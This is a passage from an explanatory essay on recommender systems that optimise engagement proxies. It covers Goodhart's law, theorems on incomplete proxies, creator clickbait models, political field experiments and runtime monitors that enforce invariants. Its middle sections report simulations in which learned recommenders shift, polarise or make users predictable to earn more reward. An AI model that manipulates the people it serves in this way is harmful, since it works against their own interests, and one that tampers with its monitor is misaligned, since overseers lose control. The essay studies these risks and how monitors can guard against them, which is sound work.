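Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a different problem, in which an optimiser works on a proxy that includes only some of the attributes people care about. One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of all four, so it covers more than the user's own interests. Because attention and screen space are scarce, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

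In this example, no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The table shows an optimiser raising revenue and engagement quality evenly by lowering diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
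| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility, because the designers happen to have chosen the two attributes most in need of improvement. Utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are equal. The optimiser continues past this point because the proxy can still rise. Its last step raises the proxy by 1 per cent and lowers utility by 12 per cent. Setting minimum levels for diversity and well-being would prevent that step.

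Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower one of them a little more, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a better score. The argument requires that every attribute uses up some of the shared resource, that the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes, and that the optimiser runs to its limit. It doesn't show how long this takes, or that the final state is worse than the starting one. If diversity and well-being had started at 5 instead of 7, utility would have risen from 12 to 14.14.

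The second theorem concerns how low utility can fall. If an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, fully optimising the proxy will eventually push utility to or below any chosen level, however low. This holds for every proxy that leaves something out, provided that any attribute rising or falling without limit would eventually make the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

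Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an example of the second theorem, but its squared costs prevent an unlimited loss. A diversity of −3 adds 9 to the total cost, just as +3 does, so pushing diversity below zero uses resources instead of freeing them. The optimiser would stop at zero even if the floor were far lower. An unlimited loss requires a cost that keeps falling as the attribute falls.

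Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which utility is happiness plus beauty, the proxy counts only happiness, and the resource limit is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. If beauty cannot fall below zero, optimising the proxy from a starting point of 2 units of each gives a happiness of 4.25 and no beauty, which raises utility from 4 to 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, optimising the proxy would lower it to −10 to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would be −5.68. The harm in the second theorem therefore comes from the low floor as much as from the incomplete proxy.

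Neth also objects that the second theorem excludes any measure of utility with a worst possible value, although proxies can plainly fail under such measures too. He proposes a simpler condition, which is that optimising the proxy must eventually do harm if some missing attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. The recommender shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. A feed with no diversity and 5.77 of each other attribute would have a utility of 17.3, above the starting value of 16, so the condition fails for diversity and, by symmetry, for well-being. The optimiser still does harm because it drives both to zero together.

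Adding the missing attributes to the score may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can include every attribute and still fail if it weights them wrongly. In the recommender example, suppose the designers include diversity and well-being but give them a tenth of the weight of the other two attributes. Full optimisation then ends at a utility of about 15.5, still below the starting value. With half the weight, it ends at 19.0, close to the best possible. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful weightings exist but do not estimate how likely a designer is to choose one.

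### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now refers to almost any case in which a measure stops tracking its goal because someone is optimising it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure:

- **Regressional.** Choosing the highest scores also selects for error. If errors vary as much as true value does, and both follow a bell curve, a post that scores two points above average is typically only one point better.
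- **Extremal.** A relationship that held over the usual range breaks down at extreme values. An extra ten minutes of viewing may be a good sign for someone who watches for twenty minutes a day and a bad sign for someone who watches for six hours.
- **Causal.** The company raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Autoplay, for example, can increase the number of videos people watch without making any video better.
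- **Adversarial.** Other people change their behaviour because they know what the company measures, as when creators write misleading titles to get clicks.

When errors follow a bell curve, regressional failure makes the gains from optimisation smaller than they look, but a higher score still means a better post on average. The reversals in the two models are more like extremal failure, because the measure and the goal rise together at first and then diverge. Clickbait and similar tactics involve creators, and neither model includes them.

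*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which is about general-purpose AI systems, argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The two models support this for feeds. To find the peak in either table, the company would need to know the utility column, and it uses a proxy because it can't observe that column.

A company might still notice when more engagement starts to leave users worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep improving the outcome if they regularly revise the proxy to include whichever attributes currently matter most. Neth replies that this requires measuring the attributes that were too hard to measure before. He suggests that an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse may be enough, since people can stop optimising when things get worse. For feeds, even that sense may come late, as it did in Facebook's two-year test of ranking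 without some of its quality measures.

### How much value engagement ranking can lose

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) calculate how much users could lose even if they have no trouble stopping and always choose what is best for them. In each round of their model, the platform offers two items and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few enthusiasts and −1 to everybody else, for an average of zero. Engagement is how often the user picks an item.

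If enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always offering two popular items, which never reveals who the enthusiasts are. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by offering one item of each type. That policy keeps offering both types to users who choose the niche items often enough, and switches to two popular items for the rest.

The results depend on how much weight the platform gives to future rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, and with a factor of 0, only the current round counts.

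| Discount factor | Change in engagement from the mixed policy | Change in user utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The two columns differ so much because engagement has a ceiling. Users who see two popular items already pick one about 84 per cent of the time. Discovering an enthusiast's passion can raise that rate to 100 per cent at most, but can increase the enthusiast's utility many times over.

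The 53 per cent gain relies on the extreme assumption that enthusiasts value niche items more the rarer the enthusiasts are. They value an item at 99 if they are one in a hundred users, and at 999 if they are one in a thousand. The average gain therefore does not shrink as enthusiasts become rarer, but almost all of it goes to a handful of people, while everyone else has a slightly worse feed during the trial rounds. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme tastes, with a platform that did not know how tastes were distributed. They again found large gains in utility for little loss of engagement, as long as few enough users liked the niche items. The calculation shows that engagement figures can miss a large loss of utility, but it does not estimate the loss on any real feed.

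### Quitting and steering

People can leave a feed that wastes their time, and the company loses income when they do. In the two-selves model, the threat of leaving keeps users' utility from falling below zero. It doesn't keep utility near 5, because a user who gets only 0.1 more from the feed than from the alternative will still open the app.

The threat is also weaker when the alternatives are worse. With W = 1, the company can add an average of five unwanted items to each session before the user quits. If W falls to 0.75, perhaps because rival feeds have deteriorated too, the company can add ten.

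Quitting protects people only if they judge the feed correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users know how much utility to expect from a visit. Someone who expects p to be 0.5 when it is 0.9 will open the app expecting a utility of 4 and get −4. Experience should correct this mistake, unless the feed changes faster than the user learns. Posts that friends share through other apps can also draw people in before the reflective self has decided whether to visit.

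A milder option for users is to ignore content they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides on reflection whether to start an item, but impulsively how long to stay with it. The algorithm learns from what the user accepts and recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

Suppose a tempting item holds the user for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. The algorithm will favour the rewarding item only if the user accepts the tempting one less than 40 per cent of the time. Each refusal gives up whatever small reward the tempting item offered, and the benefit comes only later. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. Those with shorter horizons end up serving the algorithm's goal instead of their own. The required horizon can be long,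 partly because the algorithm's starting assumptions reflect other users who really prefer the tempting items.

Shirali finds that a signal that takes the user a little effort, such as an extra click with no direct benefit, greatly shortens the horizon. A "not interested" button could work this way, but it would still depend on the reflective self being in charge when the user needs to press it.

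### Optimising for retention instead

A company could maximise the number of people who come back instead of session length. This helps if users differ. Take the earlier example, with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and add a second user with better things to do, for whom W is 1.2. The second user quits when p rises above about 0.71, while the first stays until 5/6. At 0.71, both users have sessions of 12.5 items, for a total of 25. At 5/6, only the first remains, with a session of 15. A company that tracked total use would stop at 0.71, where the first user still has a utility of 2.5. A company that tracked only the average session among people who showed up would keep raising p, because that average rises from 12.5 to 15.

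Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking the number of users and how often they visit for this reason. Longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest that the content is moreish and low in value. But this protects users only partially, because return visits show whether a feed beats the alternatives, not by how much. The first user could have had a utility of 5 but gets 2.5 because someone else was more willing to leave, and the second gets only what their time was worth elsewhere.

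Optimising for long-term engagement does not remove the conflict either. In Besbes and colleagues' model, for any given discount factor, offering only popular items still maximises engagement if enthusiasts are rare enough. The model assumes that users return every round, so it accounts for how much the platform values future engagement but not for the risk of losing users. On a real platform, some neglected enthusiasts would leave, which would give the company a reason to look for them. But if they are one user in a thousand, their departure would barely show up in an experiment.

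## How ranking changes users and creators

The models described so far hold users' tastes and the supply of posts fixed. On a real platform, ranking can change both. It also determines what the company learns about its users, which can change a feed even when users' tastes stay the same. A company that looks only at its engagement figures may see the same rise in all three cases.

### What the system never learns

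A recommender learns how much someone likes a kind of video by showing it to them. Suppose a user would watch 30 per cent of celebrity videos and 20 per cent of cooking videos, but the system initially estimates 10 per cent for celebrity and 20 per cent for cooking. It shows only cooking videos, and the user watches 20 per cent of them, as predicted. Because the system never shows celebrity videos, it gets no data that would correct its low estimate for them.

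Chance differences in early popularity can last for the same reason. Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose songs by unknown artists from a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. Songs with a few early downloads moved up the list, where more people noticed them. A handful came to dominate, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical copies of the site. Its quality, which the researchers measured separately, was a poor predictor of its popularity.

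Enthusiasts for niche items, like those in Besbes and colleagues' model, are especially vulnerable to this problem. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a recommender that fills gaps in its data on one user with the behaviour of others. If it explores too little, it recommends the majority's favourites to a minority with different tastes. Majority users can correct this by deliberately engaging with a niche item, but not so much that the system misclassifies them as members of the minority. In a survey of 100 users, 32 said they had engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some recorded engagement therefore reflects an attempt to steer the algorithm rather than what the user likes.

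### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people off the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The platform ran the campaign as a randomised experiment, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a constant to the score of every reminder for 10 per cent of users. The boost stopped once one reminder had appeared in the user's feed, which typically contains about 400 videos a day.

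The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the control group.

| Measure | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Between about +3.6% and +6.9% |
| Total app use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |
| Live-stream viewing | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

These figures are averages over everyone in the group, but only 18.5 per cent of them received a reminder clip, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. If the campaign affected people only through the clips, those who received one because of the boost spent 93 per cent more time on the app at night that week, which is a remarkably large response to one short video.

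Luo and colleagues think that the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that the reminders produced data the ordinary feed would not have, which the system used to make the feed more engaging. Changes in its recommendations fit this account. After the campaign, games made up about 4.07 per cent of the treated users' recommendations, against 3.92 per cent for the control group, while books, cars and current affairs lost share. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in celebrity fans' feeds. There was no change in live streams, which are outside the short-video recommender, and this counts against the idea that the clips simply made people like the app more.

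The randomisation makes the rise in use credible, but the explanation is an inference, because the researchers could not observe the recommender's updates. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, proportionally less than games, anime or sports. People who had got used to staying up might also watch more games, in which case the system was responding to a new habit rather than correcting an old mistake. Luo and colleagues expected the feed to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are within the margin of error.

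The campaign was meant to reduce night-time viewing, but night-time use was still higher two months later. A company that judged the campaign by how many people saw a reminder would have called it a success. The study did not measure sleep or well-being, so people may have enjoyed the extra viewing.

### Why a system can gain by changing tastes

The sleep-reminder result needs no change in what users like. A different problem arises when recommendations alter tastes and the system earns its reward over many steps. Suppose a system makes two recommendations to someone who clicks on 50 per cent of gardening videos and 40 per cent of political rants. Seeing one rant raises the chance that this person will click on the next to 80 per cent, while gardening videos change nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

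| Plan | First click | Second click | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if tastes had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rants twice | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A myopic system, which maximises only the next click, recommends gardening both times. A system that maximises total clicks recommends rants, giving up 0.1 expected clicks at the first step to gain 0.3 at the second. If a click at the second step counts for γ times as much as one at the first, the system prefers rants when 0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, or γ > 1/3. The system can change the user in this way without anyone instructing it to, and its designers may not know that it can.

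The company might not be able to tell from its logs whether ranking has changed users' tastes. Suppose that tastes are fixed, and that half of users click on 80 per cent of rants while the other half never click on any. Then 40 per cent of users click on the first rant. If the system sends a second rant only to those who clicked, 80 per cent of them click again. The click rate rises because the system has found people who like rants, but the logs could show the same rates if it had created them.

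### Simulations of induced preference shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. A system trained only on the next click usually doesn't learn to make users more predictable, because the benefit comes later. The paper shows that changing the training method can lead a system to learn this even if the reward stays the same.

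In one test, an action lowered the system's reward by 0.5 immediately and raised it by 1 at the next step. Systems trained to maximize only the current step's reward almost never learned to take it. When the researchers trained many systems in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, systems in large populations often did learn to take it.

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site whose users grew more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and visited more or less often depending on how much they liked it. Copying the best of 20 recommenders every ten steps made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without copying. Rotating the systems among different groups of users, so that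 none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A/B tests resemble this copying of winners, and they run for weeks. A ranking model that predicts only immediate behaviour could therefore come to shift users' tastes, because the company would favour versions that happened to shift them. The analogy is imperfect because A/B tests compare far fewer versions and staff decide which one to keep.

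In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how recommenders change users' preferences. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, and some tastes made users more predictable than others. The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to maximise total engagement over many steps. They valued users' choices by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

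| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on users' current tastes, the measure that corresponds to engagement. But what users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Training on all three measures largely solved this problem but lowered engagement by 30 per cent. The myopic recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction as the long-term one, though less strongly.

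A real company can't observe users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from what users had seen and chosen. Its estimates ranked the long-term recommenders in the right order but overestimated the harmful one's combined score, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. The two added measures are also imperfect, because people often have good reasons to change their tastes. Carroll and colleagues suggest using them to flag recommenders for investigation, not to define harm.

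*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for this kind of manipulation. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect users' later preferences.

In one simulation, researchers trained a recommender to choose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources in sessions of 30 steps. They assumed, based on research into polarisation on social media, that partisans who saw content from the other side would become more likely to click on content from their own. The recommender learned to identify which side a user was on, then show mostly opposing content. This got few clicks at first, but it made the user more partisan and brought in more clicks in the second half of the session. The recommender did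 not do this with centrists, whose preferences it could not shift. A simple rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then favoured the most successful source got about as many clicks. Polarising users therefore had little benefit, but the recommender learned to do it each time the researchers retrained it.

In all three studies, the researchers simulated users who could be changed. The results show that learning algorithms can find and use ways to change those users, but not that real people are as easy to change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". It is also unclear how many platforms train recommenders in a way that would reward such influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other major platforms had begun to integrate reinforcement learning, while De Pasquale and colleagues describe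 its use in recommenders as still largely experimental in 2026.

### Creators compete for the ranking

Creators also respond to what the ranking rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who each choose how much quality and how much clickbait to put into a post. Clickbait here includes any trick that raises engagement but makes the post worse for the user, such as needless offence. In one version of the model,

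engagement = quality + clickbait

cost to the creator = quality + γ × clickbait

value to the user = quality − clickbait ÷ t + α

Clickbait takes γ times as much effort to produce as quality, where γ is less than 1. The user's tolerance for clickbait is t, and a post made with no effort has value α. Users reject any post whose value to them is below zero. The system recommends the remaining post with the highest engagement, and its creator earns 1.

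Clickbait takes less effort to produce than quality, so creators who compete seriously add as much of it as users will accept. Users accept more clickbait only if the post is also higher quality, so the posts with the most clickbait also tend to have the highest quality. If t is 1 and α is 0, creators match each unit of clickbait with a unit of quality, and users get exactly zero value. In the two-selves model, a company produced the same result by making its feed more moreish, but here competition among creators is enough to produce it.

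Quality can fall when clickbait takes more effort to produce. With two creators and the same values of t and α, the average quality of the recommended post is 0.67 if clickbait takes no effort and 0.44 if it takes half as much effort as quality, because creators have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking formula could improve content, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. But in this example the user gets zero value in both cases, so the extra quality only makes up for extra clickbait.

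Ranking by engagement can even leave users worse off than random recommendations would. Suppose α is 1 and adding clickbait takes no effort. Engagement ranking again leaves users with nothing, because creators add clickbait until the value of 1 is gone. If the system picked acceptable posts at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or clickbait, and users would keep the whole value of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking does worse than random selection whenever α is positive and all users have the same tolerance. When tolerance varies between users, either method can do better.

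Ranking by engagement can also hurt the platform. If users fall into many groups with very different tolerances for clickbait, each creator can realistically aim at only one group and has little reason to invest in quality. In one such case, where adding clickbait takes creators no effort, average quality falls to at most 1 divided by the number of groups, while ranking by quality would keep it at two thirds. With enough groups, ranking by quality can also produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. Platforms can't observe quality directly, but this result gives them a commercial reason to try to estimate it.

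In the model, users know before opening a post whether it is worth their time, but clickbait often works by making this hard to judge. The evidence that quality and clickbait go together is also weak. Using data from the Twitter audit, Immorlica and colleagues measured clickbait by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a form of engagement, so the result may show only that angry tweets get more likes.

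In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated creators who repeatedly rewrite their work to rank higher. A language model ranked documents such as product descriptions and news articles, so the setting is closer to AI search than to a social feed. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers found the five features, such as length or the number of statistics, that best distinguished the top 10 per cent of documents. A second language model then rewrote about 29 per cent of the other documents to resemble the top ones, and a third model judged quality.

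At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended to be slightly better, but this link weakened in all six subject areas. The correlation fell by 0.068 on average, and from 0.202 to 0.095 for web documents. When Gao and colleagues had documents in three of the areas rewritten towards random targets, the correlation fell much less or rose slightly. Resemblance to the winners became a less useful guide to quality, but the documents did not generally get worse. Average quality hardly changed in several areas and improved for retail documents.

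### Field experiments on political attitudes

Researchers have also tested whether changing real people's feeds changes their political views. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of three prominent experiments, which had more than 20,000 participants each on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Participants who were switched to a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant change in how far apart people were on the issues, how they felt about the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

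*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) found that reordering users' feeds changed how they felt about the other party. The researchers recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party and those who saw more felt colder, in both cases by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

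*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. These users became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

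These findings conflict less than they appear to. Both experiments that replaced the whole ranking found no detectable change in hostility between parties. Replacing a ranking changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, uncivil content fell but untrustworthy content rose, and the two could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only posts that seemed likely to affect hostility. Their result shows that a feed's contents can affect how people feel about opponents, but not that an ordinary engagement ranking does so by the same amount.

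The X experiment also suggests why turning a ranking off may do little. People who used the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists and kept following them after leaving it. A chronological feed can therefore preserve the influence of an earlier ranking. Guess and colleagues tested only what happened when existing users left the ranked feed, so their result cannot rule out that the ranking had influenced those users before the experiment.

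The platforms and periods also differed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that during the 2020 study, Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so the control group did not see Facebook's usual feed. X's ranking in 2023, by contrast, promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news outlets.

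The participants in these experiments were a tiny share of each platform's users, so creators had no reason to post anything different. If creators respond to ranking as they do in the models, changing it for everyone might have effects that none of these experiments could measure.

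## Invariants, and why an optimiser breaks them

An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment a recommendation system runs, regardless of any gain from breaking it. Companies and regulators can declare one when they want a guarantee that, for example, a particular 14-year-old will stop getting recommendations at a set point, or that harmful videos will stay rare even during a bad week. A better proxy doesn't provide this guarantee, because it improves a feed only on average.

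Consider an invented video feed whose owner has declared three limits:

- **L1.** The feed makes no recommendations to a user under 16 who has already watched for 60 minutes that day.
- **L2.** Of any 10 videos in a row that the feed shows a user, at most 2 are on sensitive topics, such as dieting or self-harm.
- **L3.** Borderline videos, which come close to breaking the platform's rules without doing so, make up less than 0.5 per cent of recommended views each week.

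Platforms have several weaker ways to express the same concerns. The table shows how each might deal with borderline videos.

| Form | Example | What happens when more borderline videos would raise engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce their share of views | Staff weigh the goal against other goals |
| Penalty | Subtract 2 minutes from each one's predicted watch time | The feed shows those whose predictions outweigh the deduction |
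| Guardrail metric | Reject any change that raises their average share by more than 0.02 percentage points | Smaller increases pass |
| Policy in prose | "We avoid recommending borderline videos" | The result depends on who interprets the sentence |
| Invariant | Keep their share below 0.5 per cent | The feed gives up the engagement |

A guardrail metric looks most like an invariant, but it only limits the effect of one change at a time. Ten changes that each add 0.02 points would all pass, and together they could take the share from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. Nobody can check a policy written in prose until someone decides which videos count as borderline, what period to measure, and how many are too many.

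Stating an invariant does not ensure that the feed satisfies it, and even a precise invariant can be badly chosen. L3 covers all users together, so the feed could meet it while showing one user in 250 only borderline videos. L1 and L2 apply to each user separately, so they do not have this gap.

### Which limits a monitor can guarantee

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes each run of a program as a sequence of states and classifies requirements on the program by whether a violation happens at an identifiable point. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", and a run that breaks it reaches a point after which nothing could repair the violation. ("Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't imply danger.) A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite part of a run can break it. "Every new video eventually gets a viewer" is a liveness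 property, because a video nobody has watched in a year might still get a viewer tomorrow.

The distinction matters because software can prevent many violations of safety properties just before they happen. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that check each step a program is about to take and halt the program if the step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about future steps, so it can't allow a violation that later steps might make up for. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

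Some rules fail this test because one run doesn't contain enough information to judge them. Checking "The feed does not use a person's health to choose videos" requires knowing what the feed would have shown if that person's health had been different. Other rules pass once they include a bound. "Every new video gets a recommendation before the feed makes another 10,000" is a safety property, and a monitor could enforce it by holding back the 10,000th recommendation until the feed has recommended the new video. A bound of ten minutes would also make the rule a safety property, but no monitor could guarantee it, because time keeps passing after the program is halted.

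*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this point precise by separating actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. One of its example rules forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by refusing logins until enough time has passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of time after a request. A monitor cannot enforce this one because the violation happens when time passes, which the monitor can observe but not block.

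L1 resembles the login rule. The monitor observes the clock and the user's viewing, and it blocks recommendations, which the platform controls. Whether a rule can be enforced depends on its exact wording. "No under-16 watches for more than 60 minutes" would be harder to enforce if teenagers could keep watching through search or links from friends. The platform could not guarantee that "every under-16 sees a break screen within one second of the sixtieth minute", because the app might freeze at that moment.

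L2 is also enforceable, and the monitor needs very little memory. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) represents a safety property as a simple machine that changes state as the program runs. The bad thing is a step for which the machine has no permitted move. For L2, the state records which of the last nine videos were sensitive. There are 46 possible patterns with at most two sensitive videos, and in 36 of them two were sensitive, so the next video must be ordinary. The monitor can substitute an ordinary video instead of shutting down the feed, as long as the pool contains one. It must keep its record from one slate to the next. If it checked each slate of 10 separately, two sensitive videos at the end of one slate and two at the start of the next would give the user four in a row.

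L3 is harder to enforce because a violation happens only when the week ends. A share of 0.8 per cent on Wednesday does not violate it, since enough ordinary views by Sunday could bring the share below 0.5 per cent. A monitor can neither postpone the end of the week nor make people watch ordinary videos, so L3 is a safety property that no monitor can guarantee as written.

The owner can replace it with a stricter rule in the form of a running budget. Let *n* be the number of recommended views so far this week, and let *r* be the number of borderline recommendations the feed has made this week, whether or not anyone has watched them. The monitor allows another borderline recommendation only if

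r + 1 < 0.005 × n

If each recommendation leads to at most one view, the borderline share can never reach 0.5 per cent. New views only increase *n*, and *r* grows only when the monitor allows it. Unwatched recommendations must expire at the end of the week so that they don't use up the next week's budget without the monitor detecting it. This is an invariance argument, which shows that a condition holds at the start and that no permitted step can break it. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rely on such arguments.

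Under the running budget, the feed can't make its first borderline recommendation until the week has had 201 views, and after a million views it can have made at most 4,999. The stricter rule also blocks some weeks that would comply with L3. A week with 100 borderline views among the first 10,000 and none among the next 90,000 would end at 0.1 per cent, well within the limit, but the monitor would have stopped the feed after 49 borderline views. Schneider notes that enforcing a stronger rule also enforces the weaker one, but may forbid runs that the weaker rule allows.

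Schneider sets out two further conditions for these guarantees. The monitor must observe every relevant step, which for L1 includes autoplay, notifications and videos that the app downloads at minute 59 and plays at minute 70. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. If the experiments that tune the ranking could change the definition of "borderline", they could loosen L3 without anyone deciding to.

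### The argument for a conflict

A monitor would have nothing to do if the feed stayed within its limits anyway. The argument that it won't has four premises:

1. The feed with the most engagement lies outside the limit.
2. The objective leaves the limit out, or only puts a price on breaking it.
3. The optimiser is strong enough to reach the limit.
4. The platform makes errors when it measures violations.

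A feed with no monitor can break its limits even if the platform measures violations perfectly. Measurement error explains why violations can continue after the platform installs a monitor.

### Whether the limit costs engagement

If sensitive videos held viewers for 4 minutes and ordinary ones for 5, a feed that ranked by watch time would rank ordinary videos higher even without L2. L2 would not reduce watch time, so there would be no conflict. Likewise, L1 makes no difference to a teenager who watches for 40 minutes a day, but it may reduce watch time by half an hour a day for one who would otherwise watch for 90 minutes.

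The premise probably holds for borderline content in the short term, since Zuckerberg observed that posts near the limit of Facebook's rules draw more engagement. It may fail in the long term if borderline videos are like the "trashy" ones whose demotion eventually raised YouTube's watch time. Even then, the platform would need to enforce L3, because short experiments would favour versions of the feed that broke it.

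The premise can also become true later. Interest in a sensitive topic may surge after a celebrity's death, and creators may learn to make more gripping videos about it. A limit that the feed met easily in March may therefore be hard to meet in April without losing engagement.

### Putting a price on violations

Suppose a sensitive video has a predicted watch time of 8 minutes and an ordinary one has 5. If the platform subtracts a penalty of 2 minutes, the sensitive video scores 6 and still ranks first. A penalty of 4 minutes lowers its score to 4, so the ordinary video ranks first. Then the sensitive video's predicted watch time rises to 9.5 minutes, perhaps because of a news event or a retrained model. Its score is now 5.5, so it ranks first again even though the penalty hasn't changed.

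The table extends the example to 10 places in a feed, assuming that the pool contains plenty of both types and that the user watches each item for its predicted time.

| Rule | Sensitive videos, at 8 minutes each | Total watch time | Sensitive videos, at 9.5 minutes each | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or limit | 10 | 80 | 10 | 95 |
| Penalty of 2 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 95 |
| Penalty of 4 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 95 |
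| At most 2 in 10 | 2 | 56 | 2 | 59 |

No penalty in the table produces the mix that L2 allows. Each one either removes all sensitive videos or has no effect, because it applies to every sensitive video, not just the third. On a real feed, predictions vary from video to video, so raising the penalty would remove sensitive videos more gradually, but the number left would still depend on the predictions.

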